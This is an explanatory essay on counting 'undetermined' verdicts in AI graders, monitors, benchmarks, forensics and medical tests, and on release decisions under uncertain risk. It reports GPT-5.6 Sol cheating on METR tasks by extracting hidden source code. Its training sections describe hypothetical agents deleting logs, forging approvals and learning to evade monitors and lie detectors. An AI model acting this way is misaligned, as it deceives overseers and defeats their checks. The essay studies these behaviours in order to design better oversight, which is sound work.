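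Majority voting hid some of the conflicts. Xu had complete votes for 27 of the panel's 28 errors, and in 13 of them one grader had declined to choose a side. One of the 13 errors involved the claim that waving the British flag leads to arrest. The evidence refuted the claim in general but described legal disputes over flags in Northern Ireland. One grader chose "conflicting", but the other two outvoted it.

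The separate checker splits each claim into parts and looks for mixed evidence on each part. It flagged 13 of the 28 errors, but also 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. For example, it blocked a correct verdict that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime, because it found mixed evidence on a side detail.

The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. When Xu cut them to the four label names with a short gloss for each, the newer models chose a side on 59% to 64% of conflicting claims. Xu concludes that the detailed wording avoids these errors without adding false "conflicting" labels, but the reported figures seem to contradict the second part of that conclusion, since the short wording produced 2 to 15 fewer false "conflicting" labels per 100 one-sided claims.

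A middle version of the instructions kept the definition of "conflicting" and the ban on choosing a side, but dropped the list of situations and the examples. This made little difference to GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but the error rate rose by 13 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and by 25 for Mistral Small 4. A developer who changes the grader model should therefore retest the instructions.

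Listing the evidence first helped three of the four newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate fell from 29% to 18%, but its false "conflicting" labels on one-sided claims rose from 9% to 20%, which means much of its gain came from using the label more freely. The improvement was real for gpt-oss-120b, whose error rate fell from 48% to 39% with no increase in false labels.

### Labels without an independent check

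All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels being right. Xu planned an independent check but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers labelled 20 claims under the same written rules. They agreed on ten. One reviewer marked three claims as conflicting, and the other marked two different ones. A separate reading found that nine of the 20 claims had no definite condition for being true, for example because they gave no date or used a word like "unfair" without a standard.

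Some of the graders' errors may therefore be defensible, and the true error rates are unknown. Comparisons between two sets of instructions are more reliable because both were tested on the same claims and labels. VitaminC-Mixed has a different problem because its sentence pairs come from before and after a Wikipedia edit, and the later sentence may simply be more up to date.

The hosting service can also affect the results. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b with the same instructions on two services, the verdicts differed on 22% of claims. The model chose a side on 48% of conflicting claims on one service and 39% on the other, so a gap of a few points between two graders means little.

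### When several ratings are acceptable

The two reviewers' disagreement is an example of a wider problem, in which the criteria reasonably allow more than one rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Of the six reasons for an undetermined verdict, this problem is closest to an unclear rule, though missing context can also cause it.

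Developers usually choose a grader by comparing its ratings with people's. The standard method is forced choice, in which each rater must pick one rating. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every rating they would accept.

Forced choice can select the wrong grader. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly toxic, and raters would accept either rating for the other 20. When forced to choose, people mark those 20 "not toxic". Grader A does the same but also misses five of the clearly toxic comments. Grader B gets every clear case right and correctly identifies the other 20 as acceptable under either rating, but marks them "toxic" when forced to choose.

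| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people under forced choice | 95% | 80% |
| Correct on whether "toxic" is an acceptable rating | 75% | 100% |

A does better when the graders must choose a single rating. But a moderator who wants to remove everything that could reasonably count as toxic needs B, because B finds all 40 such comments when it can mark both ratings, while A finds only 15.

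Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices aren't enough to recover which ratings people would accept, unless the options cover every combination of ratings. For a yes-or-no question, developers can fix this by adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. This can also save money, because in simulations one rating per item with complete options was as good for choosing a grader as three ratings per item without them.

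In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, graders chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the researchers' method. In a toxicity rating example from a preprint of the study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first of eight graders under forced choice. Mistral Small came seventh, but it was the best when the researchers considered all acceptable ratings.

The toxicity result depends on an assumption about which other answers the original raters would have accepted, because they had to choose only one. An earlier version of the study varied the share of people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" but would also have accepted "toxic". Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the better grader when this share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was better at 30% and 40%. The proof implies that the original ratings can't show which share is right.

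A third option can also hide a difference that people do see. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that a grader's "tie" between two answers is appropriate when people are split, but loses information when people agree that one is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes 3,662 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally, although one answer in each pair was better by the reference standard. When asked to compare them directly, with "tie" as an option, GPT-5 picked one answer 97.9% of the time and its accuracy was 78.5%, so rarely using the third option was mostly right here.

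### Whether reasoning training helps

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason at length made them worse at noticing when a question can't be answered. It tested models that answer questions, not graders, so the evidence about graders is indirect. The test has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight is unknown.

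In a comparison of two reasoning models with the versions developers had trained them from, reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. Giving one of these models more room to reason made its answers more accurate, but it abstained no more often, and sometimes less. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, much as Xu's graders could identify a conflict and still choose a side. Training that rewards guessing may be part of the cause.

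These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem has persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in them than in their ordinary versions. The reasoning models wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

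Training models to abstain seems to help. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain and explain what was missing handled unanswerable questions better overall than much larger models on the study's own test. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention in both kinds of model with instructions describing when to abstain, without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. But *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that such instructions work well when evidence is missing and poorly when it is misleading.

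Xu turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum in the newer graders, so the study can't show whether longer reasoning would have made them better or worse. A developer would have to test this on the grader they use.

### Designing the labels and the checks around them

The findings support separate labels for missing and conflicting evidence. Xu's panel could distinguish the two, labelling 77% of conflicting claims "conflicting" and only 4% "not enough information". For claims without enough evidence, it labelled 69% "not enough information" and 14% "conflicting". The two labels also require different fixes. Where the criteria are vague, the developer would know from a label such as "either rating is acceptable" to rewrite them.

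AI graders sometimes use no-verdict labels where people would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offered a "not applicable" option for rating conversations. One of the graders tended to give this option more probability when human raters had chosen it more often (a correlation of 0.62 over 25 conversations).

However, adding a "could not determine" option doesn't necessarily improve the remaining verdicts. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a model could accept, reject or defer an agent's step before the step ran. On retail tasks, the model deferred more when it judged eight steps at a time instead of one. It also rejected 75% of the harmless cases it did decide, up from 16%.

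Developers can check whether a grader uses a label correctly by testing it on pairs of cases. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models the same questions with and without the correct answer among the options. With the answer present, abstention ranged from zero to 63% across models. Removing the answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, so most of the abstaining had little to do with whether an answer was available. To test a grader of agent sessions, a developer could take a log in which the user approves a deletion, remove the approval, and see whether the verdict changes from "pass" to "undetermined".

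Every verdict should also come with a reason in a form that software can check. The grader could quote the evidence for each side, name anything missing, and state whether the missing fact could change the verdict. The last item matters because incomplete evidence can still be enough for a verdict, as when one clear fail means the whole session fails. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) found that models handle such cases badly in medicine. They judged too early more often than they abstained needlessly, and reducing one error increased the other.

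A second component can then decide whether to issue the verdict. The fresh-context question from Xu's study looks promising for this, although the study did not try it as a remedy. Holding back every verdict where GPT-5.6 Terra later found two sides would have caught 29 of the 44 errors on conflicting claims, but it would also have held back six of the 80 correct verdicts on one-sided claims.

The balance is worse when conflicts are rare. In the AVeriTeC development set, from which Xu took part of the sample, only 38 of 500 claims are conflicting. At the same rates, the check would catch about seven of 11 errors and hold about 26 correct verdicts. That may be acceptable if a held verdict needs only a quick second look, but not if each one takes an expert an hour.

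The second component that Xu tested, which combined the checker's veto with a confidence threshold, has less support. The checker's findings helped to rank verdicts by how likely they were to conceal a conflict. But when Xu compared the combination with a confidence threshold alone at the same coverage, the combination did better at some coverage levels and worse at others. Methods with error guarantees offer a more careful way to set the threshold.

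A second component can also introduce errors that go unnoticed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 abstentions by a fact-checking system. The grader itself had abstained in 15 of them, but in the other 18 it had reached a verdict and a rule had replaced it with "not enough information". Across ten graders, the rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In the final results, the grader seemed to abstain too often. The researchers found the cause only when they recorded the verdict before and after the rules applied, which any system with a second component should do.

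## Counting undetermined cases in results and in training

Even if every tool keeps its undetermined verdicts separate, someone eventually has to turn the verdicts into a rate. Suppose a developer runs an agent 1,000 times, and the monitor passes 870 runs, fails 30 and returns "undetermined" for 100.

| Treatment of the 100 undetermined runs | Calculation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% |
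| Count them as fails | 130 / 1,000 | 13.0% |
| Drop them | 30 / 900 | 3.3% |

If the monitor's passes and fails are all correct, the true rate is 3.0% plus a tenth of the share of undetermined runs that are violations. Dropping the undetermined runs amounts to assuming that this share is 3.3%, the same as among the other runs. That is reasonable if the runs are undetermined because a disk failed at random, but not if they are undetermined because they are hard to judge. Very long sessions, for example, may be too much for the monitor to read and also give the agent more chances to break a rule. If 40 of the 100 undetermined runs are violations, the true rate is 7.0%, about twice the reported rate.

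Dropping undetermined cases can also make an agent look better when it destroys evidence. Suppose a new version of the agent commits the same violations but deletes the logs for 20 of the 30 that the monitor used to catch. The monitor now fails 10 runs and cannot determine 120, so the failure rate falls from 3.3% to 1.1% (10 of 880). If undetermined cases count as fails, the rate stays at 13.0%.

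The way undetermined runs are counted can even reverse a comparison between agents. An agent with 960 passes, 40 fails and no undetermined runs has a violation rate of 4.0% under any method. It looks worse than the original agent if undetermined runs count as passes or are dropped, and much better if they count as fails. A report should therefore give all three counts, which for the original agent are 870 passes, 30 fails and 100 undetermined. Readers can then calculate any of the rates, which they couldn't do from "3.3%" alone.

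### Three time horizons for one model

METR had to make this choice in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It usually measures a model's *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this as the length of task on which a model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone.

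To estimate it, METR has the model attempt a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, several times each. It marks every attempt as a pass or a fail and fits a curve to the results. The curve that METR uses can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the model should succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of twelve-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks.

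GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

A reviewer may be certain that the model cheated in a given run. But the run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, and that is the question the time horizon is supposed to answer. Suppose the model attempts a task six times, with one honest success, two honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 17% if cheats count as failures, 67% if they count as successes and 33% if METR drops them. For the whole suite, METR reported these results:

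| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR calculates the intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random from its results, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval.

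The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is an extreme example of the problem with dropping hard cases. Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so little remained to show where GPT-5.6 Sol starts to fail. The limit is high because of that missing data, and it isn't evidence that the model could do five-year projects.

None of the intervals accounts for the uncertainty about how to count cheating. The interval from 5 to 40 hours doesn't contain the 71-hour estimate, so a reader who saw only the standard result would think the measurement was much more reliable than it was. METR published all three estimates but considered none of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still drew conclusions about the model's risks from other evidence.

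### Results at the ceiling of a test

A measurement can also fail because the tasks are too easy. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds on nearly all of them, the results can show that its horizon is long but not how long. "Above 16 hours" may be a well-supported verdict even though the exact figure is undetermined.

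Estimates become fragile before a model reaches that point. METR put the time horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. In another check, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper, even though the change could only improve the model's results.

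METR revised its tests in November 2026. In its update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming more difficult to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added tasks that should take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new scale, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Longer tasks let the tests measure more capable models, but they don't settle how to count a run in which the model cheated. Open-ended tasks may produce more doubtful cases because software can't check the answers.

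METR faces a similar choice with the human times behind the measure. It usually averages the times of people who completed a task and leaves out those who failed. But if someone gives up after ten hours, the task probably takes that person longer than ten hours, so leaving out the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

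A questionable counting rule can leave a trend nearly unchanged if it affects all models about equally. But some models cheat much more than others. If newer models cheat more, counting cheats as failures instead of discarding them changes the trend as well as each model's horizon.

### "Inconclusive" in firearms examination

Forensic scientists, whose findings can help send people to prison, have argued for years about how to count undetermined cases. A firearms examiner compares marks on a bullet from a crime scene with marks on bullets fired from a known gun. The examiner can report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different gun) or "inconclusive".

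Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, analyse a 2023 proficiency test in which none of the questioned bullets came from the known gun. Examiners gave 840 answers, excluding those for one very easy comparison: 161 wrong identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusives. The error rate is 19.2% if inconclusives stay in the total but don't count as errors, 37.2% if they are left out of the total, and 67.6% if they count as errors.

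The first of these figures alarmed the profession because earlier tests and studies had usually reported error rates of about 1% or less. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reported false identification rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, based on 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners. But according to *A call for open science in forensics*, well over 40% of the comparisons in that research, known as Ames II, were inconclusive. Suppose 1,000 comparisons of bullets from different guns produce 7 wrong identifications and 400 inconclusives. The error rate is 0.7% if inconclusives count as correct, 1.2% if they are excluded, and 40.7% if they count as errors. An examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would have a false identification rate of zero but would provide no useful information.

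It seems too harsh to count every inconclusive answer as an error, since some bullets are too damaged to support any conclusion, but too lenient to count none. In the easy comparison, the questioned bullet came from a different type of gun with visibly different grooves. Of 279 examiners, 275 ruled out a match, but three answered "inconclusive". A committee of the examiners' professional association had suggested that this might not be an error if the difference was not "discernible". Scurich and Albright convincingly reply that the difference was discernible, since 275 examiners had seen it.

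For the harder bullets, the test can't show which "inconclusive" answers were justified. Its answer key records which gun fired each bullet, but not whether the marks were clear enough to tell. Marking an "inconclusive" answer right or wrong requires a separate judgment about the evidence. The same goes for AI oversight. If a developer stages a violation and then removes half the log, the developer knows what the agent did, but "undetermined" may still be the right verdict based on what remains.

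An inconclusive answer can also be evidence about the truth. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* that examiners often answered "inconclusive", and did so more often when the cartridge cases came from different guns. Suppose examiners answer "inconclusive" for 20% of pairs from the same gun and 50% of pairs from different guns. If both kinds of pair are equally common, an inconclusive answer raises the chance that the guns were different from 50% to 71%. That could help a defendant, and Guyll and colleagues say prosecutors should disclose such results to the defence.

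In AI oversight, the missing information may well point towards guilt, especially if agents sometimes hide what they did. A developer can check this by investigating a random sample of undetermined cases and counting how many turn out to be violations. This gives a better estimate than applying any of the three rules, though it works only for cases that further evidence can settle.

### Unreadable scans and the 3×2 table

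Medical researchers use a simple format that preserves the undetermined cases. A study of a diagnostic test usually reports a 2×2 table, with positive and negative results for people who have the disease and people who don't. A *3×2 table* adds a row for results that nobody could interpret. For a monitor tested on cases with known answers, it might look like this:

| Monitor's verdict | Violations | Harmless cases |
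|---|---|---|
| Fail | 60 | 20 |
| Undetermined | 30 | 80 |
| Pass | 10 | 900 |

The monitor caught 60% of violations if undetermined cases count as passes, 86% if they are excluded, and 90% if they count as fails. The corresponding false alarm rates are 2.0%, 2.2% and 10.0%. Readers can calculate all six figures from the table.

In 2012, Schuetz and colleagues applied the format to CT scans of the heart's arteries. These scans are sometimes too blurred to read. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26 reported enough detail to build both kinds of table. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) reanalysed those 26 studies in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, handling the unreadable scans in four different ways.

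| Treatment of unreadable scans | Diseased patients detected | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Count as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Count as wrong either way | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Schuetz and colleagues recommended the last approach, which they called "intent to diagnose". It counts an unreadable scan as a missed disease in a sick patient and as a false alarm in a healthy one. They argued that dropping unreadable scans makes the test look better than it is.

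Ma and colleagues disagree. They show that dropping unreadable scans gives an unbiased estimate of the detection rate among sick patients if, among patients with the same disease status, whether a scan is readable is unrelated to what it would have shown. This holds even if sick patients have more unreadable scans than healthy ones, although the estimated share of people who are sick would then be wrong. In their simulations, counting every unreadable result as wrong lowered the estimated detection rate by 12% or more of its true value.

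That is a good argument when scans fail for unrelated reasons, but all of the simulations assumed this. If the disease is hardest to see in the same patients whose scans are hardest to read, dropping those scans will overstate the detection rate. Monitors probably face this problem often, since a confusing session is both more likely to be undetermined and more likely to get the wrong verdict if the monitor has to guess.

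The two camps also partly answer different questions. Excluding unreadable scans gives an estimate of how well doctors interpret readable ones, but a doctor deciding whether to order a scan also needs to know how often it will be unreadable. The choice can make a large difference to measured accuracy. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of candidates for heart-valve replacement, 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Overall accuracy was 87% with those vessels excluded and 66% with them included.

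Counting every unreadable result as possible disease can keep a test from clearing most healthy patients. *Diagnostic performance of quantitative coronary artery disease assessment using computed tomography* reports on 100 patients, 84 of whom had at least one unreadable segment of artery. When the researchers counted such segments as possible disease, the scans missed no sick patients but cleared only 11.4% of the healthy ones. A monitor that counts "could not determine" as a fail could likewise clear few of the acceptable sessions if most sessions contain something it can't determine.

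### Scoring rules that make abstaining worthwhile

Many AI tests have no third category in their scoring for undetermined answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its marking instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

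When answers are marked only right or wrong, a model never gains by abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76. The second model would rank higher on a leaderboard, although it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the instructions should state openly. For a chosen confidence threshold t, the scores are

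- right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that is correct for a threshold of two thirds.) With t at 0.75, the guesser in the example scores 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, while the model that abstains still scores 70.

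Some human examinations have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the threshold matters because the right level of caution depends on it. If the penalty were hidden, a cautious model would do well on tests with a high penalty and badly on the rest. A model given the threshold can adapt to each test.

The rule is a version of Chow's, and developers can also use it to train or test monitors. They would give 1 point for a correct pass or fail and 0 for "undetermined". With a penalty of 99 for a wrong pass and 3 for a wrong fail, the monitor does best if it passes cases with a violation probability below 0.01, fails those above 0.75 and abstains in between, which is the same deferral band as in the first example of Chow's rule.

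Harsh penalties for wrong answers can hinder training. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but can't yet tell its good answers from its bad ones. With the threshold t at 0.75, it loses 0.6 points per answer on average, so it does best by always abstaining. It may then stop producing answers it could have learned from. A developer could start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves.

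Another option is to reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models give an answer and a confidence q. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that score. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore gets a higher expected reward both by being right more often and by reporting its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues report that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards can harm calibration, whereas this reward improved both accuracy and calibration. A developer can set the abstention threshold after training instead of building it into the reward.

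### What a model learns from a monitor's doubt

Besides scoring a monitor on its verdicts, a developer can use those verdicts to train the agent that the monitor watches. How the developer counts "could not determine" verdicts then affects what the agent learns to do.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task in a session that the monitor passes, 0 for not completing it, and −1 if the monitor fails the session. If the agent works honestly, it completes the task 60% of the time and earns 0.6 on average. If it takes a forbidden shortcut, it completes the task 90% of the time. The monitor fails any session in which it can detect the shortcut, but if the agent deletes the relevant log, the verdict is "undetermined".

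If the developer counts undetermined cases as passes, the hidden shortcut earns 0.9, and training will push the agent towards breaking the rule and deleting the log. This can happen even if the agent doesn't plan it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more.

If an undetermined verdict counts as a fail, the hidden shortcut earns −1 and honest work is the better choice. But some honest sessions will be undetermined. If 20% are, honest work earns only 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28. The agent can recover the lost reward by making its work easy to check, for example by logging its approvals, which is what the developer wants. It can also avoid tasks that tend to leave little evidence. Worse, it could take the shortcut and forge an approval, which earns 0.9 if the monitor always accepts the forgery.

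Skipping undetermined sessions in training avoids rewarding hidden violations or punishing honest work that the monitor couldn't check. But the agent then learns nothing from the sessions where its behaviour is in question. Training may also still make hidden shortcuts more common, because the agent has to replace the visible shortcuts it stops taking with something else.

The closest experimental evidence concerns lie detectors. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained models on pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In this kind of training, a labeller chooses the better answer in each pair, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The researchers simulated a cheap labeller who usually prefers an undetected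 lie, and an expensive one who usually recognises the lie.

A probe read the model's activations and flagged answers that looked deceptive. It had no "undetermined" verdict, but a flag played a similar role, as a suspicion that the developer could either investigate or punish. In the standard method, flagged answers went to the expensive labeller. In a cheaper variant, called SOLiD-Defer, every flagged answer received a low score, whether it was a lie or not. (Despite the name, this variant doesn't defer anything to a reviewer.)

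The scores were 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. The variant also gave −1 to truthful answers that the probe flagged by mistake. The researchers' formula turns each pair of scores into the chance that the labels favour the lie:

| Truthful answer | Lie | Lie preferred if flags are investigated | Lie preferred if flags are punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| not flagged | not flagged | 73% | 73% |
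| not flagged | flagged | 12% | 12% |
| flagged | not flagged | 73% | 95% |
| flagged | flagged | 12% | 50% |

When the probe misses a lie, training on its labels usually teaches the model to deceive, so the outcome depends on the probe catching most lies. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers after training for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The lower rate for the larger model is encouraging, but 14% is still high.

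Punishing flagged answers worked about as well as investigating them when the probe caught at least 90% of lies. In a 70-billion-parameter model, both methods left roughly 10% to 20% undetected lies. The methods also performed similarly in another test, even when the probe wrongly flagged up to about half of the truthful answers. The table helps to explain why. If the probe catches 99% of lies and independently flags half of truthful answers, the labels favour the lie in about 13% of pairs with investigation and 31% with punishment. Punishment makes the labels much worse, but they still favour the truthful answer in more than two thirds of pairs.

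Punishing doubt could still be harmful. Every pair in the experiment contained a truthful answer and a lie, so the probe's flags usually helped to separate them. In ordinary training, both answers are often honest, and punishing a flagged one then teaches the model to avoid whatever set off the probe, such as an unusual style or subject. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't measure how training affected the models' other abilities, so they might have missed this kind of damage. They also didn't test skipping flagged answers.

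They also used the probe only to label the pairs, because earlier research had found that models trained directly against a detector can learn to evade it. An agent that loses points whenever its monitor is uncertain is being trained directly against that monitor, so it has a direct incentive to remove the uncertainty, honestly or dishonestly.

When further evidence can settle a case, it is therefore better to investigate some undetermined sessions than to give them all the same reward. Suppose the developer treats doubt as a pass but investigates a random 10% of undetermined sessions and gives a reward of −5 for each violation found. The hidden shortcut now earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.31, about half as much as honest work. If the evidence is permanently lost, investigation can't help, but a modest penalty for undetermined sessions at least gives the agent a reason to preserve its records.

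Developers should also track all three counts during training. If fails drop from 5% of sessions to 1% while undetermined sessions rise from 2% to 10%, a chart of fails alone shows only improvement. The agent may have become more honest and happened to receive harder tasks, or it may have learned to leave less evidence. Comparing its logs on the same tasks before and after training would help show which.

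## Release decisions when tests cannot settle the danger

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine many test results with staff surveys, expert opinions and outside reviews. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company does this. Several teams test different versions of the model for dangerous abilities, and the assessment uses the highest score any version achieved. Another team criticises their report. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then decide which safeguards the model needs.

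Small doubts about individual risks add up. Anthropic considered eight ways in which Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. A developer who is 98% sure that each risk is low can be only about 85% sure that all eight are low, if the judgments are independent. But such judgments often share evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three of the eight judgments rely on the same assessment of the model's behaviour, so a flaw in that assessment would weaken all three.

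### The burden of proof

The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The developer could release a model unless someone shows with, say, 95% confidence that it is dangerous, or release it only if someone shows with the same confidence that it is safe.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Release unless shown dangerous | Release only if shown safe |
|---|---|---|
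| 2% | release | release |
| 30% | release | hold back |
| 70% | release | hold back |
| 97% | hold back | hold back |

The rules lead to opposite decisions for every model between 5% and 95%. Criminal courts apply the first kind to defendants, and drug regulators apply the second kind to medicines. A developer usually has more options than the table shows, because it can also release a doubtful model with stricter safeguards.

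### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic took that middle course in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time tied dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed the next level if it reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. The second condition put the burden of proof on showing that a model did not need the stronger safeguards.

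Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, while saying that it did not yet know whether the model needed them. It had concluded that ASL-3 was unnecessary for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The new safeguards included classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against model theft, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions, and said it might loosen the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

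The verdict here was "undetermined", but Anthropic acted as it would have for a fail. It published both the verdict and the action, so nobody had to take the safeguards as a sign that the model was dangerous. The precaution also caused fairly little disruption, because classifiers of this kind can work while refusing very little real traffic.

### A threshold that became harder to rule out

By February 2026, there was also doubt about a second threshold, AI R&D-4, which covers models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out this ability, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them.

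A model that fails short research tasks surely can't replace a researcher, but one that passes them may still be unable to manage a project for months. These tests can therefore show that a model is below the threshold, but never that it has crossed it. As models improve and start to pass, the result changes from "below the threshold" to "undetermined".

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, based mainly on staff impressions and a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could do the job, even with better tools in the near future. METR reports that three of them had first said the model likely could with such tools, and two had said it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worries that the follow-up put pressure on them. Even if the final answers are taken at face value, a result of zero out of 16 is compatible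 with as many as about 17% of all staff believing the model could do the job, using the same 95% bound as for selective error.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its policy required a sabotage risk report for models that had crossed that threshold, but when it released Opus 4.5, the company had already promised to write one for every frontier model stronger than Opus 4.5. This made the uncertain verdict matter less, because Anthropic did much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, without having to decide whether it had.

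### The "zone of ambiguity"

Two weeks after that statement, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained that models had clearly approached some thresholds, but that the science of testing could not show whether the models had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".

Biology was the main example. The models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. For example, finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help someone fix a failed experiment (Batalis, 2026, *What Did We Actually Measure?*). Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

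Anthropic could act on this doubt within the company. Its policy made safeguards a condition of release, which gave staff a reason to build better classifiers, and ASL-3 proved feasible. Persuading others was harder. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to use in urging governments and competitors to act. But "we can't rule it out" is a good reason for a company to take precautions itself and a much weaker reason for a competitor to accept the same burden, especially if the competitor finds the same test results reassuring.

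Anthropic also attributed the rewrite to a political climate opposed to regulation and to requirements at higher levels that one company might be unable to meet. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the strictest of its own security levels currently impossible to achieve.

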